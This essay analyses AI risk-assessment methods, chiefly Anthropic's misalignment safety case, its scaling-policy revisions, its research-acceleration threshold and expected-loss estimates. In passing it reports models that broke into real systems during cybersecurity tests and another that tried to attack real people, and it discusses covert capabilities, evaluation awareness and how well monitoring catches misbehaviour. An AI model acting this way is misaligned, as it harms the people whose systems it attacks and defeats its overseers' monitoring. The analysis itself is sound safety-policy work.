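Anthropic divides the risk into three types of misalignment: known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent. As thezvi explains, it then breaks each one down into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The last factor, mitigation failure, is the share of harm that safeguards do not prevent. It is 0.1 if they prevent 90% of the harm and 0.5 if they prevent only half, which makes the risk five times as high.

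Anthropic considers this factor separately for several kinds of threat. It thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from most reversible threats inside the company, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for use outside the company, where it considers catastrophe less likely to begin with. Anthropic's argument meets most of CARMA's definition because Anthropic includes the possibility that safeguards fail, roughly estimates how likely that is, and takes that into account in its conclusion.

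The estimates are vague, however. "Likely" could reasonably mean anything from 60% to 95%. If safeguards prevented 60% of the harm instead of 95%, the remaining harm would be eight times as large. A medium rating would be fairer for this case, since Anthropic takes safeguard failure seriously but doesn't say how often it expects safeguards to fail.

That doesn't necessarily contradict CARMA, which rated safety cases as a general method in 2025. Anthropic chose to estimate how often its safeguards fail, but a developer can write a safety case without doing so. An inability argument, for instance, hardly depends on safeguards. The low rating is therefore defensible as a description of what the method guarantees, but it is not a reason to dismiss a particular safety case that does more.

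Anthropic's case does worse on repeatability. In its release documents for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic now rates catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. *The Next Web* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff disagreed about the change. thezvi read the same document and leaned towards "medium".

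thezvi points out that Anthropic has no strict definitions for these levels, which makes such disagreements hard to settle. The blogger also notices a problem of logic. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk includes that risk and can't be smaller than it, so "very low" was never available as a verdict on the total.

### Eleven months without filters

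The same report also disclosed a mitigation failure involving chemical and biological weapons, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with such weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and give feedback for training. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped someone with dangerous intentions.

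One setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the two protections failed together. An assessor who treated logging as a backup for the filter and multiplied their failure rates as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of both failing on these platforms.

Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything that people had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though the content of a handful of conversations could have both legitimate and harmful uses.

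Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The review is good evidence that nothing terrible happened, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts, but much weaker evidence that the company's other safeguards work. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The gap also affected Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which came out while the filters were still off. Anthropic now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". This correction appears in the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons and is separate from the new rating for misalignment.

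To meet CARMA's standard for robustness, assessors have to consider whether each safeguard is present everywhere they assume it is, as well as how well it works. In February, a better estimate of how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests would not have helped, because it would not have applied to a platform where no classifier was running. Finding such gaps is partly a problem of coverage, because nobody can estimate a safeguard's failure rate on a platform that is missing from the analysis.

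### Incidents that a search missed

A later discovery is more directly relevant to the misalignment argument, which relies heavily on Anthropic's ability to notice when something goes wrong. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake. It found three incidents in which models broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

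Anthropic found the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

thezvi had already asked whether a company that overlooked the first three incidents for so long could be confident of noticing a misaligned model. The objection has some force, but these were tests by an outside partner, and Anthropic's argument is mostly about models at work inside the company. Failing to notice a misconfigured test in old records does not prove that Anthropic would miss sabotage of its own research. It does make the claim harder to accept without direct evidence, such as trials in which staff plant examples of misbehaviour and measure how many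 their colleagues catch.

Another possible defeater was still unresolved in September because Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts from AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. Those transcripts could affect Claim 2, since they record misalignment in one of the two models the argument covers.

### The risk of arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The people who write safety cases usually want the system to be approved. In 2011, Nancy Leveson, whose work on accidents led to STPA, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that this invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson's remedy is to have analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe.

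The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

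Anthropic's reliance on experience with earlier models resembles the Nimrod reasoning. Past safety is evidence, but it weakens as models gain new abilities and people give them more access. Anthropic at least treats it as one of four reasons, and acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly in larger models.

That acknowledgment is one of four limitations Anthropic lists for its argument. The others are that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. All four are possible defeaters, and publishing them is a partial answer to Leveson. But thezvi complains that in several places Anthropic concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. A list of defeaters does little to counter confirmation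 bias unless the developer also says how much each one lowers its confidence.

Anthropic also had a version of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web reports that the model's review described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail had there been more time. The review was useful because it found specific faults, but its praise is weaker evidence because Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed.

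Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers in this position can test the logic of an argument, but they are unlikely to discover a platform that the company forgot to include. Reviewers with more access to company data can also challenge the facts. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although Anthropic thought they had not.

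### What safety engineers say is missing

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to AI safety cases. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the practices behind it. Engineers in those industries begin a safety case early in development and revise it until the system goes out of use. Many AI researchers have instead treated the safety case as a document that a developer writes after building a model, to justify releasing it.

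They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one part of the safety case. A manufacturer would be unlikely to convince anyone that an engine is safe by arguing that the test planes didn't crash, but an AI developer that relies mainly on tests of a finished model is making much the same argument.

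An AI safety case that covered all of development might explain why the developer left certain biology data out of training, or why it rejected a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also want the case to cover the organisation. They criticise earlier work that seems to treat a company's safety culture as relevant only for less capable systems, and argue that more capable ones may need a good safety culture even more.

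They warn that without this connection to everyday decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever the developer has already decided to do. Haddon-Cave found something similar in the Nimrod inquiry.

According to Feakins and colleagues at York, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues objected that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues say this misreads British military practice, in which safety work continues until equipment leaves service.

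These replies defend safety cases as engineers intend them, but they work less well for the safety cases developers might actually write. Greenblatt worries about people under commercial pressure to reach a particular conclusion, and starting the safety case earlier does not remove that pressure. It could even give a company more time to become attached to its argument.

The AI researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise also have a partial defence. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focus their influential framework on release decisions, and they say developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Other researchers have discussed safety throughout a system's life, though Feakins and colleagues find that discussion too brief.

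Anthropic's August report meets some of the York researchers' demands. It includes an argument about how the company trained its models and describes a review before staff begin using a new model widely. Anthropic also updates the report periodically and has corrected an earlier verdict. But most of the report's argument still concerns what Anthropic would expect to see if a finished model were misaligned.

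Any AI developer may find it hard to do much better at present. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but that nobody can easily break a modern AI model down into parts in this way. An engine maker can explain why a design choice makes a blade less likely to crack, but an AI developer that removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the finished model to find out whether the dangerous ability is gone.

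## Guidance for future decisions and responsible scaling policies

A safety case covers one system in one setting, but a developer also has to decide what to test next, what to prepare for and when to stop. The CARMA table has three columns for such guidance. PRA has a high rating in all three. Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) have a medium rating for threat surface guidance and prospective analysis, and a low rating for guidance by system property. Companies write RSPs specifically to guide future decisions, but their ratings are modest, mainly because the table has no column for the decision itself.

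### What guidance a developer needs

If a developer's next model will be able to run its own code for days at a time, assessors could use threat surface guidance to choose which harms to investigate. They could use guidance by system property to check whether anyone would notice a break-in overnight during a run, and prospective analysis to track how long successive models can work unsupervised.

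The developer also needs to know what to do with the results. If tests show that the model can break into most small companies' networks, the developer could release it anyway, restrict it to verified customers, build better safeguards first or stop training larger models. A method guides decisions if it narrows these options in advance. For this to work well, the developer has to settle which results require a response, what the response will be, what happens if it can't respond that way, and who can change these rules.

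Benchmarks and evaluations do not by themselves guide future decisions. A safety case supports a particular decision, usually about a release, but the developer can write it after seeing the results. The main purpose of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) is to guide decisions, but the CARMA ratings leave out decision guidance. Whether RSPs deserve a high rating for it depends on how firmly they bind the companies that write them, which has changed a great deal since 2023.

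### The original if-then design

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, it wanted to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly, so it made conditional, or if-then, commitments. For biological weapons, the design worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone create a dangerous weapon.
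2. It regularly evaluates its models to see whether any of them has reached the threshold.
3. If one has, Anthropic must have stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic pauses.

The last step attached a consequence to the others. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

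Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, the levels for the most capable models, largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood those models better.

A model could also cross a threshold between tests, so the first policy called for evaluations every three months. It also called for a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests should remain below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the algorithms.

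The design had some success. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

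### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

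Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk. It began tracking the elicitation gaps, but in version 2.0 (October 2024) it also extended the evaluation interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. These reasons were plausible, but the changes loosened two of the four requirements that Anthropic had missed.

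In the same version, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is safer if the old tests would have missed something, but it also gives the company more discretion to decide what distance is enough.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. It dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. Then, in the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but changing the requirement so close to activation would worry anyone who wanted the safeguards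 fixed in advance.

After these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

### Version 3.0 and the policy now in force

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and changed that promise, and it has amended the policy four times since. Version 3.4, from July, was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the two designs, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for the newer one.

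| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards are missing | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations, but may choose to at other times |
| Role of competitors | None, by Anthropic's later account | Their progress and safeguards determine whether Anthropic must delay |
| Form of the safeguards | Safety levels with required controls or standards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
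| Main public documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, from version 2.0 | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to show at each threshold. For example, once AI can do most AI research, a developer should have a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

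It does commit to delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

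Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but that is much weaker than the old promise.

The Roadmap sets public goals for safety work, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, and said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. The goal was useful because it had a deadline and a standard that Anthropic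 could have failed to meet. An earlier goal, to launch ambitious security research projects, was easier to satisfy because it required only starting them.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also review earlier decisions and report any Roadmap goals it missed. This is more than most companies publish, but the reports mainly require Anthropic to explain its decisions, while the old design was supposed to determine some of them.

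### One threshold, from wording to decision

The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) shows how much judgement can separate a written rule from a decision. AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger sooner, so Anthropic treats this ability as a risk in itself. Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which has three conditions:

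- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

Doubling has a particular meaning here, because progress multiplies. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Double the rate means fitting two such years into one, so growth would have to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If yearly growth is normally g and is actually a, then

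acceleration factor = log a / log g

and the threshold is a factor of 2. A year of 18-fold growth might look like a doubling, but its factor is only about 1.3.

The hardest number to establish is g, the rate at which AI would have advanced without much help from AI, because nobody can observe it. Anthropic has to estimate g and, as a check, compare the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Small disagreements about g can change whether Anthropic meets the threshold. With 81-fold growth, a g of 9 gives a factor of exactly 2, which meets it, but a g of 12 gives 1.77, which does not.

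Anthropic then has to judge what caused the acceleration. It revised the threshold in July 2026 partly to settle the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the pace might stay the same. But whatever is slowing research down might be temporary. If a chip shortage had been hiding the effect of automation, for example, progress could jump when the shortage ended.

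Anthropic's decisions in 2026 reflect these difficulties. In February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate to show it. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures.

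Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what happened next through the documents that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it wrote in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

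Allowing a decision to rest on expectations is sensible. Anthropic acknowledged in the filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards, and that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A company that waited for a clear trend in benchmark scores would be acting on research it had finished months before. On this point the policy supports prospective analysis well, and arguably deserves a higher rating than CARMA's "medium". But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

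### What meeting the threshold changed

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP just before its shares began trading. This probably refers to the same decision about automated R&D. The word "activated" fits ASL-3 in 2025, when dormant safeguards came into force, better than it fits version 3.4 of the RSP, which works differently.

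At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, ambitious security research, which it had already launched by April, and better red teaming, a goal it completed in October. Crossing the threshold therefore confirmed the need for existing work more than it prompted new work. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

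Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated R&D threshold. In November it declared the threshold met but did not say that any existing model had crossed it. Read literally, the requirement might not apply until a later model does. The delay commitments are worded more broadly and also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but they still depend on what its competitors are doing.

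Larger changes came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the release of some models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited the use of another inside the company. He said the six-week delay could grow if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

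Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, as he asks readers to suppose, the waits would add at most 84 days.

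These delays put a company with strong competitors at a real disadvantage. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes stop when its safeguards aren't ready, but weaker evidence that its policy works. Version 3.4 does not include the 14-day wait or the six-week delay, and Amodei presented both as voluntary, so someone who had read only the policy in October could not have predicted them.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unconditional pause

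Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite of its policy is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

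Anthropic also found thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. On biological weapons, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but says its uncertainty made it harder to persuade anyone else to act.

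Finally, a single company may be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have made its higher safety levels easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Instead, it said openly that it could not keep the promise.

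These arguments differ in strength. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear, but they do not by themselves justify giving up the pause. Anthropic already had a workable way to handle unclear evidence, which was to assume the worst and add the safeguards. The argument that the highest safeguards are impossible can even support the old rule, since an if-then commitment is meant to stop a company that can't make its next model safe.

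Most of the case therefore rests on the collective action argument, and on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies often copy one another's good practices because job candidates and customers reward them. If that influence is strong, an unconditional commitment to pause might also spread, and dropping the commitment would forfeit that chance. But a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by halting development of its main product, so the spread of RSPs after 2023 doesn't show that rivals would copy a real pause. The November delay is a small test of whether they would. Johnson reports that Anthropic hoped it would encourage other leading companies to call for a broader halt.

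Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He prefers legislation that applies to everyone. Anthropic has already moved in that direction. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company said in its October Roadmap that rules on releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.

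### Thresholds that the company can change

A threshold offers little guidance if the company can move it when a model gets close. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

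It has used this power often. It changed the wording of the automated R&D threshold in April and July 2026, and announced in November that it had met the threshold. In May it narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if it could substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and use a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The Anthropic Risk Report from August covers both revised thresholds in its introduction. thezvi found the new R&D wording harder to follow but acceptable, and objected that the weapons threshold now considers only whether a model can replace an expert, leaving out other ways it could help, such as making existing experts much faster.

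There is a good case for allowing revisions. Anthropic's first RSP had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. If it was right, a fixed rule would have diverted effort from more serious dangers. Anthropic also publishes a changelog and marked-up versions, so readers can see what it changed.

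Anthropic declared the R&D threshold met four months after the July revision, which counts against the suspicion that it moves thresholds only to avoid crossing them. But by then, crossing it had much smaller consequences. Critics who look only at the wording of thresholds can miss this, because a company can weaken its policy without moving a threshold by changing what happens once it is crossed.

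Anthropic could give firmer guidance and keep most of its flexibility if, when it loosened a rule, it applied the change only to models it had not started training. It could still tighten a rule immediately. A developer that discovered a badly designed threshold would have to keep using it for one generation of models, which might be expensive, but it could no longer relax a rule for a model it had nearly finished.

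### How far CARMA's objections still apply

Wisakanto and colleagues criticised RSPs for sorting risks into coarse categories, considering a narrow range of threats and treating continued scaling as the default. Anthropic has partly answered the first criticism through its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its RSP has only four main thresholds (two for weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated R&D), but the Risk Reports contain much finer detail, such as the eight-claim argument about misalignment in the August report. The low rating for fine grain is fair for the policy alone but too harsh when the reports are included.

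The range of threats covered is still narrow. Anthropic limits the RSP to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms in separate policies. It has no cyberattack threshold, which thezvi finds odd. OpenAI does have one, and the stronger safeguards it required for Astra are an example of the original if-then design applied to cyberattacks. Anthropic's definition of automated R&D covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It says that current models are probably strongest in this field and that it is easier to assess than the others.

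The objection about scaling is stronger against the current text than it was in 2025. The old policy also assumed that development would continue, but development was supposed to stop if a safeguard was missing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can continue in most circumstances if it explains its reasons. One reason it may give is that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If this reason plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must discuss its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to warn the public, and the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

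Those conditions make the argument harder to use carelessly, but they can't fix one flaw in it. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and a criminal who can't use one will use another. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make almost no difference, so all five keep selling, even though withdrawing all five would remove most of the danger.

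## Harm severity and probabilistic risk assessment

Responsible scaling policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's abilities are only the source of the risk. A developer that adds safeguards when its model crosses a threshold still doesn't know how much harm they prevent or how much risk remains. To work that out, it has to estimate how severe the possible harms are and how often they would happen. CARMA gives only safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) a high rating for considering severity.

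### Likelihood, severity and exposure

A company that ranked its risks by likelihood would put a 10% chance of losing $1 million this year ahead of a 0.01% chance of losing $10 billion. As with the attacks on the shop and the hospital, the expected losses give the opposite order:

0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million

The likelihood of harm over a year depends partly on exposure, which is how often the situation arises in which harm could occur:

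expected harm per year = exposure × chance of harm each time × severity

If software suggests a dangerous drug dose in one answer out of 100,000, a clinic that asks it 10,000 questions a year would get a dangerous answer about once a decade. A national service that asks the same software 100 million questions a year would get about 1,000 dangerous answers a year, although each wrong dose is just as serious. Exposure and severity both raise the total harm, but they call for different remedies. The developer could reduce exposure by limiting who can ask about doses, and severity by capping the dose the software can suggest.

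### A copyright estimate

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates what copyright lawsuits might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users. The estimate multiplies a benchmark score by figures for exposure and severity.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 10 per user per day |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts | 1% | Real chatbot conversations |
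| Share of those that succeed | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's copyright results on HarmBench |
| Share of successes that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits per takedown notice |
| Typical award | $31,591 | 202 US awards from 2011 to 2020 |

These figures imply 36,500 jailbreak attempts a year, about 219 successes and 0.44 lawsuits, for an expected cost of about $14,000. The reviewers round the factors to orders of magnitude and report roughly $10,000. They present the estimate as an illustration, not a forecast.

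A lawsuit every two or three years seems far too many for such a small platform. The 0.2% is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, which copyright holders send after they find a copy. They would never see most private chatbot answers, so the true share is probably much lower. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject, not just copyright. The reviewers acknowledge that this probably overstates the copyright risk, although some users may get infringing text without a jailbreak.

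The award figure, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. It is a geometric mean, which represents a typical case but gives little weight to very large awards. Expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average, which can be much higher. For awards of $1,000 and $1 million, the geometric mean is about $31,600 and the ordinary average is $500,500. If the 202 awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the reviewers' summary figures suggest, their ordinary average is around $400,000 and the platform's expected cost rises to about $180,000 a year. The choice of average affects the estimate far more than a more precise benchmark score would have.

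### Same failure rate, different burden

The reviewers also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to US teenagers who need mental-health support. In some scenarios the teenager describes the problem openly, and in others it emerges indirectly or over several messages. A judge model scored the answers on five skills from clinical practice, such as showing empathy and understanding.

The reviewers estimated how many relevant conversations each chatbot has per month. They multiplied this by the seriousness of the situation and by how far the answers fell short, and called the result the potential-harm burden. This figure is useful for comparing products and setting priorities, but it is not a count of teenagers who were harmed.

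In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the reviewers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these users and Claude only 3%.

That is a 20-fold difference in exposure, but the difference in burden is smaller because Claude's answers fell short by about 1.4 times as much on average, after weighting for seriousness. A parent choosing between the two should therefore care about the quality of each conversation, where Claude did slightly worse, while a health agency deciding which company to approach first should care about the total burden, which is much larger for ChatGPT.

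The comparison between the two products is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the reviewers' assumption about how often teenagers have such conversations applies to both and cancels out. That assumption does affect their estimate that ChatGPT gives inadequate answers in about 100,000 conversations about self-injury each month. The factor of 1.4 is also uncertain, since the judge model agreed exactly with experts on only 77% of 30 sampled answers. The results for a third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, don't fit the stated formula, because its assumed reach is about a sixth of ChatGPT's but its estimated number of interactions is nearly a third of ChatGPT's.

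### Where expected loss misleads

Expected loss is an average over many repetitions, but a catastrophe may make repetition impossible. A company worth $500 million could lose $1 million every year for decades, but it could not survive losing $10 billion once. Societies can also absorb losses spread over time that they could not absorb all at once. A thousand accidents that kill one person each have the same death toll as one accident that kills a thousand, but the single accident may overwhelm every hospital in the region. A large enough disaster may leave nobody to repair the damage or learn from it.

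Experience is little help in estimating such risks. If the chance of the $10 billion loss is 0.01% a year, the company has a 99.8% chance of getting through 20 years without it. If the chance is 0.1%, which makes the expected loss ten times larger, the company still has a 98% chance, so it could hardly tell from its own records which figure is right.

The average also depends heavily on the worst outcomes, which people know least about. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method, in which experts give a range for the average value of each quantity but not for the full spread of outcomes. The method therefore probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately. Assessors can also report the chance of exceeding a stated loss, such as a 2% chance of more than $1 billion in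 damage this year. A regulator could then set one limit for average losses and a stricter one for catastrophes.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, the size of the possible harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than a precise probability. This rule is good for deciding what to investigate but less reliable for deciding what to do. An event that would kill 500 million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year has an expected toll of 500 deaths. At one in a billion, the expected toll is half a death. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an event without precedent, so the person who chooses the estimate largely determines the policy.

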